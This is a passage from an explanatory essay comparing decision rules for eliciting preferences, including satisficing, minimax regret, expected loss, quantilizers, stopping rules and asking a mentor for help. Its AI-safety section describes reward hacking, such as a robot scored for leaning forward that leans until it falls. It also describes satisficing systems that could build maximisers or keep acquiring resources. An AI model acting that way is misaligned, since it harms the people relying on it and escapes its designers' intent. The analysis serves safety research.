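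Simon's remedy is to raise the level when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower it when they are hard to find. A persistent searcher can look for new options instead of lowering it. The agent in *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) lowers its goals step by step until some option meets them all, but never below a fixed minimum for each. Without those minimums, a system could keep lowering its goals until it accepted anything.

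### Stopping when a loss above 5% is unlikely

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, apply the probable-loss rule to a person choosing one of many alternatives. Each question asks how many times better one alternative is than another, so an answer gives more information than an answer to an ordinary comparison query. Even so, comparing every pair of 15 alternatives would take 105 questions. Their method, ALEC, works as follows:

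1. The person answers a first set of questions that links all the alternatives, one question per alternative in the tests.
2. The system estimates the value of each alternative and ranks them.
3. It asks the person to compare the leader with the highest-ranked alternative that they have not yet compared with it. Once the leader has met every rival, the system moves on to the second-ranked alternative.
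4. After each answer it updates the ranking and calculates an upper bound on the probability that the leader is more than 5% worse than the best alternative. It stops when this bound is 10% or less, or when it reaches a cap of two further questions per alternative.

To calculate the bound, the system takes each rival in turn, finds the posterior probability that it beats the leader by more than the tolerance, and adds up the results:

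bound = Σ over rivals j of F(−(lead over j + 0.051) / (s√Rⱼ)).

The lead is the difference between the logarithms of the two estimated values, and 0.051 is the 5% tolerance on the same scale. The size of the errors in the person's answers is s, and Rⱼ gets smaller as more comparisons link the leader to rival j, directly or through other alternatives. F is the cumulative Student t distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If three rivals have probabilities of 5%, 3% and 1%, the bound is their sum, 9%, and the system stops. The true posterior probability may be lower, because the sum counts the same failure more than once when several rivals beat the leader.

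The system checks the bound after every answer. This does no harm because the posterior depends only on the questions and answers, whatever the reason for asking or stopping. In many other statistical tests, repeated checking makes false results more likely. In *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, Wang, Wang and Wei (2026) study searches for the best setting of a system when each trial is expensive. They account for repeated checks by dividing the permitted chance of error among all the trials at which the search might stop, with smaller shares for later ones. Both guarantees depend on a probability model of the unknown values.

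Calvo Pascual and Mazurek illustrate their method with published comparisons of seven drinks. After six comparisons, water was in the lead, and the probability that it was not the best was at most 35%. A seventh comparison lowered this bound to 14% and an eighth to 5%, so the system could stop after 8 of the 21 possible comparisons.

The main test simulated people choosing among 11 or 15 alternatives, with 1,000 runs for each combination of problem size and error level. The best possible alternative was worth nine times as much as the worst possible one. In the table, an error of 35% means a typical answer was too high or too low by a factor of about 1.35.

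| Alternatives | Typical error | Average further questions | Runs stopped by the bound | Runs that reached the cap | Loss above 5%, among runs stopped by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 16% | 14.0 of 22 | 68% | 32% | 0.4% |
| 11 | 35% | 16.4 of 22 | 51% | 49% | 1.8% |
| 11 | 65% | 18.2 of 22 | 36% | 64% | 7.6% |
| 15 | 16% | 20.2 of 30 | 70% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 35% | 23.7 of 30 | 49% | 51% | 3.5% |
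| 15 | 65% | 26.6 of 30 | 28% | 72% | 9.5% |

Compared with always asking up to the cap, the rule saved 11–36% of the further questions, or 8–24% if we count the first set as well. When the bound stopped the questions, the loss was above 5% in at most 9.5% of runs, just inside the nominal 10%. (The 95% interval for that figure runs from 6.6% to 13.5%, so the true rate could be somewhat over the limit.)

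The 10% limit doesn't cover the runs that reached the cap, between 30% and 72% of the total. In those runs the system recommended the leading option without having met its standard for stopping. The average relative loss over all runs was never above 3.6%, so most recommendations were probably good. ALEC reports why it stopped, and a person can take that into account. A system that acts on its own would need another rule for what to do at the cap, and with inconsistent users it would need that rule most of the time.

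The saving also looks smaller against a fixed number of questions than against the cap. When Calvo Pascual and Mazurek gave every simulated person the same number of questions, at least as many as the stopping rule used on average, the system found the best alternative about as often as it did with the stopping rule. The stopping rule did significantly better in one of six settings and worse in none. Its main benefit may be showing which recommendations have enough support.

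The limit also depends on what the system assumes about people's errors before it has much evidence. The figures in the table come from a cautious assumption. With a more optimistic one, the system stopped earlier, but the share of losses above 5% rose to about 17% for the least consistent people. The study had no human participants, so nobody knows yet how well either assumption fits real answers.

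Calvo Pascual and Mazurek also looked for a guarantee that doesn't rely on probabilities. They proved a condition under which an alternative that wins all its direct comparisons is certain to come first once the person has compared every pair. In the simulations, 83–96% of such winners did come first, but with 11 or more alternatives the condition could certify at most 0.2% of them. This is one reason they base their stopping rule on a posterior. The results show that certainty can be much harder to establish than high probability, although their condition is only one worst-case test and differs from minimax regret.

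### Good enough even if the estimates are wrong

ALEC needs a prior. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, propose a form of satisficing for people who have a best guess but no probabilities. They call it robust satisficing. The person sets an aspiration level, then chooses the option that would still reach it if the best guess were wrong by the largest amount:

robustness(a) = the largest h such that V(a, w) ≥ k for every w within h of the estimate.

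Suppose the system's best guess is w = 0.6, which makes plan A worth 6.8. If the aspiration level is 5, A remains good enough until w falls to 0.375, so its robustness is 0.225. Plans B and C don't reach 5 even if the guess is right, so the system takes A. If the level is 3, A's robustness rises to 0.475, but C is good enough for every w, so the system takes C. Raising the level leaves less room for error, and at 6.8 A has no robustness.

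Simon recommended satisficing because people have limited time and mental capacity. Schwartz and colleagues think it can be the right rule even for someone with unlimited capacity, because some probabilities don't exist. Their main example is a student choosing a college, who can't know how good the teaching will be, whether the best professor will leave or what she will care about in two years. They think she may be deceiving herself if she makes up probabilities and maximises expected utility. She can still ask which college would be satisfactory under the widest range of circumstances.

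They also distinguish their rule from preparing for the worst case, partly because people sometimes can't say what the worst case is. That reason matters little in the three-plan example, where the worst w for each plan is easy to find. It matters more if the range of w is a guess.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether robust satisficing avoids using probabilities. To say that one option is satisfactory under a wider range of circumstances than another, we need a measure of ranges, which seems to behave like a uniform probability distribution. Schwartz and colleagues reply that robustness is only a distance. For a student comparing colleges, one is more robust than another if more of its biologists could leave before the student became dissatisfied, and the student can compare them this way without estimating how likely the biologists are to leave.

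This reply works if everyone agrees on how to measure the distance. Suppose we compare only plans A and B, the best guess is w = 0.375, and the aspiration level is 3. Plan A fails if w falls below 0.125 and plan B fails if it rises above 0.625, so both have a robustness of 0.25. But we could equally describe the person by the ratio of the weight on speed to the weight on care, which is 0.6 at the best guess. A fails when this ratio drops by 0.46 and B when it rises by 1.07, so B is now more robust. If we use the ratio of care to speed, A is more robust. The person and the plans are the same in all three cases, so the choice of scale determines how the plans rank, as a choice of prior would.

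(Mogensen and Thorstad think that a defender may have an answer when the range consists of probability distributions, none of which has to be the true one. They find the objection harder to escape when exactly one of the possibilities is true, as we assume for w.)

They also use voting theory to explain why a robust choice should aim for "good enough" rather than for the plan that is best over the widest range of w. Suppose each value of w counts as one vote for the plan that is best at that value. A then beats B by 62.5% to 37.5%. Now add a near-copy of A with speed 10.03 and care 1.93, which is slightly better than A when w is above 0.7. The copy takes 30% of the vote and leaves A with 32.5%, so B wins. If each value of w instead counts as a vote for every plan worth at least 5 at that value, A keeps its 62.5% and still wins.

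This protection requires a fixed standard of value. Policy analysts who use robust satisficing usually define "good enough" as low regret, so that a decision won't look foolish in hindsight, but then a new option can change which of the old ones are acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, especially when the aim is to avoid catastrophe, because an outcome can be disastrous even if nothing better was possible. They admit that they compared only two voting methods, and that another method without a threshold might do better than both.

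### Satisficing to limit what an AI system does

Satisficing is also attractive for AI safety, because a system that accepts a good enough score has less reason to look for extreme actions. A reward function usually leaves out some of what people care about, so a system that pursues the highest possible score may find an action that scores well because the function doesn't count the harm it does. For example, a system told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash.

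However, a satisficing system can still do harm, even if it has less reason to. The guaranteed-value rule accepts any action that reaches the aspiration level, so it allows a plan worth 5 in speed and care even if the plan also deletes the person's files. A satisficing system could also build or hire another system that maximises, since that can be a very effective way to reach a standard. And if the system follows robust satisficing and tries to make success as certain as possible, it may keep acquiring resources to remove the last small risk of failure. Requiring a fixed probability of success, such as 95%, deals only with this last problem, because the system can stop once it reaches that probability.

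Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed the quantilizer to deal with them. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises how it works. The designer supplies a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take and how likely each is. The system ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top 10%, say, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its base probability. An action is good enough if it ranks high among ordinary actions, so the system can do better than a typical human while rarely doing anything a human wouldn't.

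If the system keeps the top fraction q, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. As long as hidden harms are never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm from imitating humans. Suppose a human is equally likely to take any of 1,000 actions, and the one with the highest score is a disaster. A maximiser always takes it, a human takes it 0.1% of the time and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it 1% of the time. The same limit makes the system unlikely to build a maximiser, provided that humans would rarely do so.

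The risk adds up over many choices. After 100 independent decisions of this kind, the quantilizer has a 63% chance of at least one disaster, compared with about 10% for the human. A designer can reduce this problem by applying the rule once to a whole course of action, but that requires a base distribution over whole tasks. That distribution also has to be reasonably safe, because the rule multiplies whatever risk the distribution already contains.

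*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) finds that the guarantee requires a limit on how much better an action can be than its score suggests. Without that limit, human behaviour might be acceptable on average only because large hidden benefits from some low-scoring actions make up for large hidden harms from high-scoring ones. A quantilizer would drop the low-scoring actions and keep the harmful ones, so only pure imitation has a guarantee in that case.

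Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people's play and a deliberately flawed score. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored for leaning forward, so the maximiser leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximiser on all three tasks, but they did not always beat imitation. A quantilizer that copied the top 1% of recordings clearly beat imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and playing video pinball. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. These tests show that quantilizing can prevent an obvious failure, but not that it reliably improves on copying people.

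Language model training often uses a looser version of the same idea. Designers subtract a penalty from the model's reward when its answers become too different from those of the original model. This is meant to prevent reward hacking, where a model earns high scores without doing what the designers wanted. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent systems omit the penalty. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested four penalty strengths on a small model that learned from another model's scores. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every strength, including zero.

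This result is stronger evidence against the penalty than against quantilizers. The penalty applies to the average change in the model's behaviour, and a high enough reward can outweigh it, whereas a quantilizer has a hard limit on how much more likely any single action can become. The experiment doesn't show that a hard limit would have worked, but it does suggest that keeping a model roughly close to its starting point is not enough.

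*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an aspiration-based agent, which is given a set of acceptable totals on several criteria rather than a reward function to maximise. The agent looks for a policy whose expected totals fall inside that set. If several policies qualify, it uses separate performance and safety criteria to choose among them.

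For example, the instruction might be to deliver between 4 and 6 units of both speed and care. None of the three plans does this, but choosing A or B with equal probability gives an average of 5 units of each. The person still receives only one plan, so if each outcome has to be acceptable, the designer must add that requirement.

The separate safety criteria are the best reply to the objection about side effects. Suppose the system knows that w = 0.4, so A is worth 5.2, B 4.8 and C 3.5. A maximiser has to take A. A system with an aspiration level of 3 can take any of them, so it can choose C if C uses fewer resources or is easier to undo, at a loss of 1.7. Satisficing allows the safer plan, but a separate rule has to make the system prefer it. Someone has to write that rule, and it can only cover the side effects they thought to measure or the kinds of action they thought to discourage.

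## Whether protection against the worst case is worth its price

Suppose that 70% of the people who need one of the three plans value only care (w = 0), the other 30% value only speed (w = 1), and the system can't ask which kind of person it is serving.

| Plan | Loss at w = 0 (70%) | Loss at w = 1 (30%) | Expected loss | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 4.2 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
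| C | 4.5 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 6.5 |

A system that minimizes expected loss chooses B, and one that minimizes maximum regret chooses A. With A, nobody loses more than 6, but people lose 1.2 more on average than with B, and 70% of them get the wrong plan instead of 30%. A satisficing system with an aspiration level of 3 chooses C, which guarantees everyone 3.5 but has the highest expected loss of the three.

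The rules can also lead to different decisions about whether to ask. Suppose now that every w between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and that answering "A or B?" adds 1.5 to the person's loss. Even perfect information would reduce the expected loss by only 1.125, so an expected-loss system chooses A without asking. A minimax regret system with a tolerance of 2 asks, because the loss from A could be as high as 6. Asking leaves people 0.375 worse off on average, but it reduces the loss of someone with w = 0 from 6 to 1.5.

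### Questions that only prove the choice is good

Much of the questioning needed for worst-case protection happens after the system has found a good policy. In Regan and Boutilier's random problems, roughly the last 50 of up to 100 queries mainly served to prove that the policy was good. Those 50 questions would take 25 minutes at 30 seconds per answer, or almost six hours at seven minutes per answer, as in the hard comparisons of CH-Wang and colleagues.

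A system with a real user has only the bound, so it could not tell that the policy was already good at 50. The researchers could tell because they had simulated the users and knew the true rewards. The system could still stop at 50 because that was enough for earlier users, but it would then be assuming that the new user resembles them, which is an implicit prior.

The number of questions needed also depends on how strict the tolerance is and how noisy the answers are. With error-free answers, halving every reward interval halves the bound, so a system with 50 unknown rewards can meet a tolerance half as large by asking 50 more questions. Halving the tolerance takes much more data when the data are noisy. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, look for trials large enough that the chosen treatment's expected result is within ε of the best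 treatment's, whatever the truth is. Here ε is a tolerance for maximum regret, with regret averaged over the chance results of the trial.

They use an inequality by Wassily Hoeffding that limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. Take two treatments with outcomes between 0 and 1, and give each to n patients. If the true difference is u, the inequality implies that the worse treatment comes out ahead with probability at most exp(−nu²). The expected regret of choosing the apparent winner is therefore at most

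u × exp(−nu²).

A large difference u between treatments is easy to detect, and choosing the worse treatment does little harm when u is small, so the bound on regret is highest at a value in between. Its maximum is about 0.43/√n, where n is the number of patients per treatment. A tolerance of 0.05 therefore requires 74 patients per treatment, and halving it to 0.025 requires 295, about four times as many.

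### Adding the cost of asking to the regret

A fixed tolerance ignores what a question costs. One remedy is to add the cost of the questions to the regret before looking for the worst case:

worst-case total = max over w of (regret of the final action + cost of the questions asked).

In the example, the worst-case total is 6 if the system takes A without asking. If it asks and the answer is free of error, the total is just the cost of the question. So it should ask if the question costs less than 6. (If the system can randomise, the limit is 3.75.)

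This way of setting up the problem goes back at least to Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), who studied a person who can either act or gather more information at each stage, and who incurs a loss for wrong actions and for sampling (*Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*). Adusumilli (2022) works out the minimax regret version for an experimenter choosing between two treatments, with a loss for every observation (*How to sample and when to stop sampling*). The treatments are like plans A and B, and the observations are like a person's noisy answers.

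Under the best rule, the experimenter multiplies the difference between the two treatments' average outcomes by the number of observations so far, stops when the result passes a threshold, and chooses the treatment with the better average. A difference of 2 after 50 observations counts as much as a difference of 0.5 after 200. If the cost of an observation rises eightfold, the threshold halves. In the hardest case, this rule needs 40% fewer observations on average to achieve the same regret as an experiment whose number of observations is fixed in advance.

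In that hardest case the experimenter also picks the worse treatment about 23% of the time, because the treatments are so similar that the burden of collecting more observations would outweigh the benefit of a more accurate choice. Adusumilli criticises methods that demand a fixed confidence of picking the best treatment because they can require the most observations when the difference between treatments matters least.

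Minimax regret has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the two treatments are still level after a long experiment. An experimenter with a bell-shaped prior would conclude that they are probably about equally good, and stop. An experimenter using minimax regret acts as if one treatment were better by a fixed amount and the only question were which one. On that assumption the tie is due to chance, so the experimenter carries on as if from the beginning. The experiment therefore lasts longest, on average, when the treatments are equally good and the choice makes no difference. A supporter of expected loss would call this a waste of the person's time, and it is hard to disagree if there is any reason to think near-ties are common.

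*The Value of Experiments in Assortment Optimization* (Ahmadnejadsaein, Bennouna and El Housni, 2026) also shows how much the first few answers can be worth. In the paper, a retailer knows how much revenue each product would bring if sold, but not which products customers like. The retailer can offer a trial range to m customers, see what they buy, and then choose a final range. Regret is the revenue lost compared with the best range.

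Suppose the most lucrative product brings in 100, and the others are evenly spread between 0 and 100. With no trial, the retailer minimizes its max regret by stocking everything above 50, which leaves a max regret of 50. Watching a single customer lets the retailer reduce this to about 34.8, but it stays above about 33.3 however many customers the retailer watches. The first customer reduces max regret by about 15.2, and all later customers together reduce it by only about 1.4.

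Regret doesn't fall to zero because, however many customers take part in the trial, their tastes could be so extreme that they would almost certainly all buy the same product, which would reveal very little about the other products. A retailer with a fixed tolerance of 30 would therefore test the same range forever. It needs to ask a different question, and adding a second trial range lowers the limit to 25, which is within its tolerance.

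Observing the first customer can also fail to reduce max regret. If half the products bring in about 100 and the other half about 12.5, max regret stays at 12.5 after one observation but falls close to zero after many. A system that judged questions one at a time would therefore never start asking, as in Boutilier's ring example.

Ahmadnejadsaein and colleagues fix the number of customers and charge nothing for them, but it is easy to add a charge. They show that m customers are enough to bring max regret within r/(2√m) of its limit, where r is the highest revenue. If each customer costs c, the worst-case total is at most

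limit + r/(2√m) + cm,

which is smallest when m = (r/4c)^(2/3). With r = 100 and a cost of 0.01 per customer, that is about 184 customers. With a cost of 0.08, it is about 46. (These numbers minimise an upper bound, so the true optimum could be different.) Unlike a tolerance, this calculation always gives the retailer a reason to stop.

### Missed gains count as much as harms

Minimax regret isn't cautious in the everyday sense, though people often describe it that way. Suppose a new policy could make people better off by as much as 6 or worse off by as much as 4, compared with leaving things as they are. Maximin rejects the policy, and a cautious person probably would too. Minimax regret adopts it, because doing nothing could miss a gain of 6, while adopting it could do harm of at most 4. If the government can apply the policy to a random 60% of the population, the maximum regret falls from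 4 to 2.4.

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) studies choices like this when even unlimited data wouldn't settle which option is better. In its main example, a government has estimates of a policy's effect in other countries and assumes that similar countries have similar effects. Even if those estimates were perfect, they would leave a range of possible effects at home. An elicitation system is in the same position if none of the questions it can ask would settle which plan is best.

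They prove that maximin keeps the status quo whatever the data show. This is a general form of Savage's complaint about the ladder. Adusumilli leaves maximin out for a similar reason: the experimenter would never run an experiment. (Maximin isn't always so passive. In the three-plan example, an answer to "A or B?" raises the worst possible value from 3.5 to 5, so a maximin system would ask if the question cost less than 1.5.)

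Minimax regret does respond to the data, but if the range of possible effects is wide enough, infinitely many decision rules achieve the smallest maximum regret. All of them sometimes choose at random, and two of them can recommend quite different policies from the same data. Montiel Olea and colleagues single out the one that randomises least often, because governments may find it difficult to assign policies by lottery. In the example with several countries, this rule randomises only if the estimated range includes both benefit and harm.

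They also show that there is no neutral way to narrow the choice. In these problems no rule, however strange, is dominated, meaning that no other rule always does at least as well and sometimes does better. If one rule adopts the policy more often than another on the same data, it does better if the true effect is positive and worse if it is negative, and the data can't show which is the case. The choice then depends entirely on how we weigh the possibilities, by a prior or by a worst case.

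One argument for giving a missed gain the same weight as a harm of equal size is that staying with the familiar option has a drawback that is easy to overlook. Manski points out in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that a society that defers to the status quo may never learn how good the alternatives are. An AI assistant that always does what it did last time has the same problem.

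The obvious argument against minimax regret is that people usually mind a loss more than missing a gain. A supporter can answer that the reward function should already include this. If harm matters twice as much, the policy's worst outcome is −8 instead of −4, and minimax regret leaves things as they are. That answer is correct in principle, but it relies heavily on the reward function. A system that learns its rewards from comparisons between new plans may never find out how people feel about any of them compared with what they have now. Calculating regret won't reveal the omission, since regret compares plans only with each other.

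### Actions that nobody can undo

The rules disagree less when people can correct mistakes. In the 70% and 30% example, if anyone who gets the wrong one of A and B notices early and can switch at a loss of 1, the maximum regret of either plan is 1. A minimax regret system with a tolerance of 2 then no longer needs to ask, and neither does an expected-loss system if asking adds a loss of 1.5. The average losses of A and B still differ by 0.4.

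When nobody can undo an action, one wrong choice can cause a lasting loss. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that must choose between two actions at the start. One leads to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"), and the agent cannot tell which is which. If rewards run from 0 to 1 over T steps, either choice has a maximum regret of T − 1. Tossing a coin halves that figure, but no rule can make it small without information from somebody else.

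The example also shows that it matters how we measure regret over time. Some research compares the agent only with a better policy starting from the agent's present state. An agent in Hell then has no regret, because nothing it does there makes a difference. Plaut and colleagues therefore run the agent and a reference policy separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards. On this measure, the agent keeps accumulating regret after a single irreversible mistake.

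Their reference policy is that of a mentor, a person who shows the agent what to do whenever it asks. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, an earlier paper by three of the same researchers (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), dealt only with avoiding catastrophe. The payoff at each step is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout minus its own.

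Small risks compound when the chances of getting through each step are multiplied together. An agent that takes a 0.1% risk at every step has less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000 steps. The average risk per step is therefore a poor target, and Plaut and colleagues instead require the total regret to approach zero as the number of steps grows. They also want the agent to become independent, so the share of steps at which it asks for help must approach zero too.

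The first result is that, in general, an agent that asks at a shrinking share of steps has worst-case regret that approaches 1. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a slight risk, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in another. An agent that asks rarely has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and over enough steps a catastrophe becomes almost certain, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

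Their second result is that both aims are possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a family that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where there is no risk of catastrophe. For some families, the situations must also be somewhat random. The agent mostly follows the policy it has learned. It asks for help if it hasn't seen the mentor take the proposed action in a similar situation, and it also occasionally asks at random to keep learning. This relies on an assumption, called local generalisation in the paper, that what the mentor does in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. The learned policy keeps wrong actions rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps each of them from being very dangerous.

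Plaut and colleagues extended this in 2025 to agents that must also earn reward in a Markov decision process where some actions are irreversible. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, both the total regret and the number of questions grow roughly in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The exponent is below 1, so the agent's average shortfall and its rate of asking both approach zero, though this may happen very slowly. If we ignore constant factors, an agent that works for a million steps would ask about 32,000 questions when n = 1 and about 534,000 when n = 10, which means asking at more than half of all steps.

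These results give a worst-case guarantee without a prior, which supporters of minimax regret have wanted. But the agent can only be about as safe as its mentor, and the 2024 paper suggests that if no reliably safe mentor exists, it may be better not to use AI for the task at all. The guarantee also requires the agent to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues describe as a major open problem. The agents in both papers limit how often they ask, but neither paper weighs the time a question takes from the mentor against the risk it removes.

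### How the choice depends on the units

Minimax regret and expected loss both compare a loss under one reward function with a loss under another, so the losses need a common unit. A probability of catastrophe has one, because it runs from 0 to 1 for everybody, but preferences in general have no natural unit.

Suppose only w = 0 and w = 1 are possible, with equal odds, and we halve every value under w = 1. At w = 1, plan A is then worth 5 instead of 10, C is worth 1.75 and B is still worth 0.

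| Plan | Max regret | Max regret after halving | Expected loss | Expected loss after halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| C | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.875 |

Minimax regret switches from A to C, and expected loss switches from A to B, although nothing about the person has changed. Someone with w = 1 still prefers A to C and C to B, and would give the same answer to every comparison query. We could get the same result by measuring speed in units twice as large, so that plan A has a speed of 5 instead of 10.

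For expected loss, a mistake about the scale has the same effect on the choice of plan as a mistake about the prior. Halving the values under w = 1 leads to the same choice as changing the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 in favour of w = 0. So if the scale is arbitrary, even a prior based on excellent data isn't enough to justify the choice.

Comparisons can't supply the missing scale, so designers use a convention. Each has its own assumption:

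- **Weights that add up to 1.** This is the convention in the three-plan example. It assumes that a point of speed matters as much to someone who values only speed as a point of care does to someone who values only care. Whether that is plausible depends on how we measure the features.
- **The worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 1.** This assumes that the distance between best and worst is equally important under every reward function. A person who hardly cares which plan the system chooses counts as much as one who cares a great deal.
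- **Regret as a share of the best value.** Wilde and colleagues use a ratio of this kind. Halving all the values under one reward function then has no effect. But the ratio assumes that there is a meaningful zero.

The second convention causes a further problem if the worst and best come from the plans on offer. In the example with equal odds, plans A and B then have the same expected loss. Adding plan D (speed 0, care 12) stretches the scale at w = 0 and makes A better than B. Expected loss thus becomes menu-dependent, although avoiding this was one of its advantages. Taking the worst and best from a fixed list of outcomes solves the problem. The gambles that Regan and Boutilier mention can then place every other outcome between the worst and the best, but they can't show whether the gap between those two is the same size under two different reward functions.

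Measuring regret as a share of the best value has the opposite weakness. In the example, the largest share lost is 75% for A, 100% for B and 65% for C, so the system chooses C. If every plan came with 6 extra points of care, the largest share lost would be 43% for A and 65% for C, and the system would choose A. Adding the same value to every plan can change the choice under this ratio rule, but not under ordinary minimax regret.

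A noisy-choice model fixes the scale only if we assume how reliable people are. In such a model, people with stronger preferences choose more consistently, so after halving, someone with w = 1 picks A over B 99.3% of the time instead of almost always. But an unreliable person with strong preferences gives the same pattern of answers as a reliable person with weak ones.

Perhaps the most natural unit for a single person is their own time. The system can ask whether they would wait ten more minutes to get plan A instead of plan B, and express every value in minutes. This assumes that a minute matters equally whatever the person turns out to want from the plans, which is more believable for one person than for a population. Using minutes also lets the system directly compare the time a question takes with the loss it might prevent.

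Satisficing can avoid the problem. If the person accepts any plan at least as good as their present arrangement, the system only needs to compare plans with that arrangement and doesn't need a scale. An aspiration level of 3 does depend on the scale, because plan C meets it before the halving at w = 1 but not afterwards.

### Evidence that would favour each side

The penalty for asking a question is probably the easiest quantity to measure, and it can make the choice of rule unimportant. With a uniform prior, an expected-loss system asks "A or B?" if the penalty is less than 1.125. A system that minimises worst-case regret plus the penalty, and can't randomise, asks if it is less than 6. The two systems therefore make the same choice when the penalty is below 1.125 or above 6. A low penalty favours worst-case protection, because the protection then adds little loss compared with the alternative.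 Between the two figures, whether to ask depends on how much we trust the prior.

Manski and Tetenov find the case for maximising expected value compelling given a credible prior, but say its supporters have struggled to explain where that prior should come from. The closer the decision, the more accurate the prior has to be. In the example at the start of this section, B has a lower expected loss than A if more than 62.5% of people have w = 0. Chajewska and colleagues had records of 51 patients. If 70% of 51 people had w = 0, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, so the true share could easily be below 62.5%. It would take about 144 records to rule that out. The new person also has to come from the same population as the records.

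Rare, large losses are harder to learn about. In the earlier example with 100 people, where each question causes a loss of 0.1, asking everyone is worthwhile if the one unusual person would otherwise lose more than 10. But a sample of 51 people has a 60% chance of including no such person, and a 95% chance of including at least one requires a sample of about 300. A prior based on a small sample can therefore predict the average loss well and still miss the losses that would justify asking.

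In that situation, knowing more about the actions may be more useful than collecting more data about people. If the system can take only actions that people can easily reverse, a preference it failed to anticipate can't cause a large loss, so the case for minimizing expected loss is strong even with a rough prior. But if one available action could delete the only copy of someone's work, a few hundred records without an objection are weak evidence that the next person won't mind.

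## What happens when answers or the model of the person are wrong

The minimax regret guarantee holds only if the person's true w is in the feasible set, and one wrong answer can exclude it. Suppose someone with w = 0 misreads the question "A or B?" and picks A. The system rules out every w below 0.375, calculates that plan A now has a max regret of 0, and carries it out. The person loses 6. If someone with w = 1 picks B by mistake, the system again calculates a max regret of 0, this time for plan B, and the person loses 10.

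Later answers can't undo the mistake, because the feasible set only shrinks. They don't reveal it either, which *Uncertainty in preference modelling* (Destercke, 2026) describes as a built-in weakness of the method. The system asks a question only if each possible answer fits some w still in the set, so some w remains whatever the person says, and the answers never contradict each other.

Mistakes are hard to avoid in a long questionnaire. If each of 20 answers independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 20 are correct is about 12%. Many mistakes won't affect the final choice, but the certificate doesn't show whether any did.

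### Allowing for mistakes in the posterior

A system that uses a posterior can allow for mistakes from the start. Suppose every w between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the question, and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong.

- The answer is "A" with probability 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6. There is then a 6.25% chance that w is below 0.375. Plan A loses 3 on average in that range, so its expected loss is about 0.19.
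- The answer is "B" with probability 0.4. There is then a 15.6% chance that w is above 0.375. Plan B loses 5 on average in that range, so its expected loss is about 0.78.

Weighting the two losses by the probability of each answer gives an expected loss of 0.425. The expected loss before the question was 1.125, so the question is worth 0.70, rather than the 1.125 it would be worth if answers were always correct. If asking adds 0.9 to the loss, a system that assumes perfect answers will ask, and its expected loss will be higher than if it had not.

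In this example, the expected loss after the question is 4.25 times the error rate, until that rate reaches about 26%. Above that, the system should take plan A whatever the person says, so the question is worth nothing. Real error rates may not be far below this. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their earlier choice in 68% of comparisons, as we would expect if each answer independently had a 20% chance of being wrong. At that rate, "A or B?" is worth only 0.275.

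The harm from wrong answers also depends on who gives them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, about 9% of people would answer "A or B?" wrongly, but most of them would be people for whom the two plans are almost equally good, so their mistakes would do much less harm than mistakes by people with strong preferences. The expected loss after the question would then be 0.10, about a quarter of the loss with a flat 10% error rate.

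Unlike a system that has certified a regret of 0, an expected-loss system may have reason to ask the same question again. With a 10% error rate, this depends on the first answer. If it was "B", asking once more is worth 0.45. If it was "A", asking once more is worth nothing, because a "B" would only return the system to its original beliefs, under which A is the best choice anyway. (This assumes that the two errors are independent. Someone who remembers the first answer will probably just repeat it.)

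### Repairing the feasible set

Researchers have proposed several ways to make minimax regret tolerate mistakes. Each weakens the guarantee, requires more questions or both.

Vayanos and colleagues add slack to each constraint. If the person picks A and the slack is e, the constraint becomes 16w − 6 ≥ −e. A's regret relative to B is 6 − 16w, so the system can certify a regret of at most e instead of 0. With a slack of 2, the certificate holds if people pick the worse plan only when the two plans differ in value by at most 2. It doesn't hold for someone with w = 0 who picks A by mistake, because A's regret is then 6.

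To set the budget for the total slack over K questions, Vayanos and colleagues suggest

budget = 2σ√K × erf⁻¹(2p − 1),

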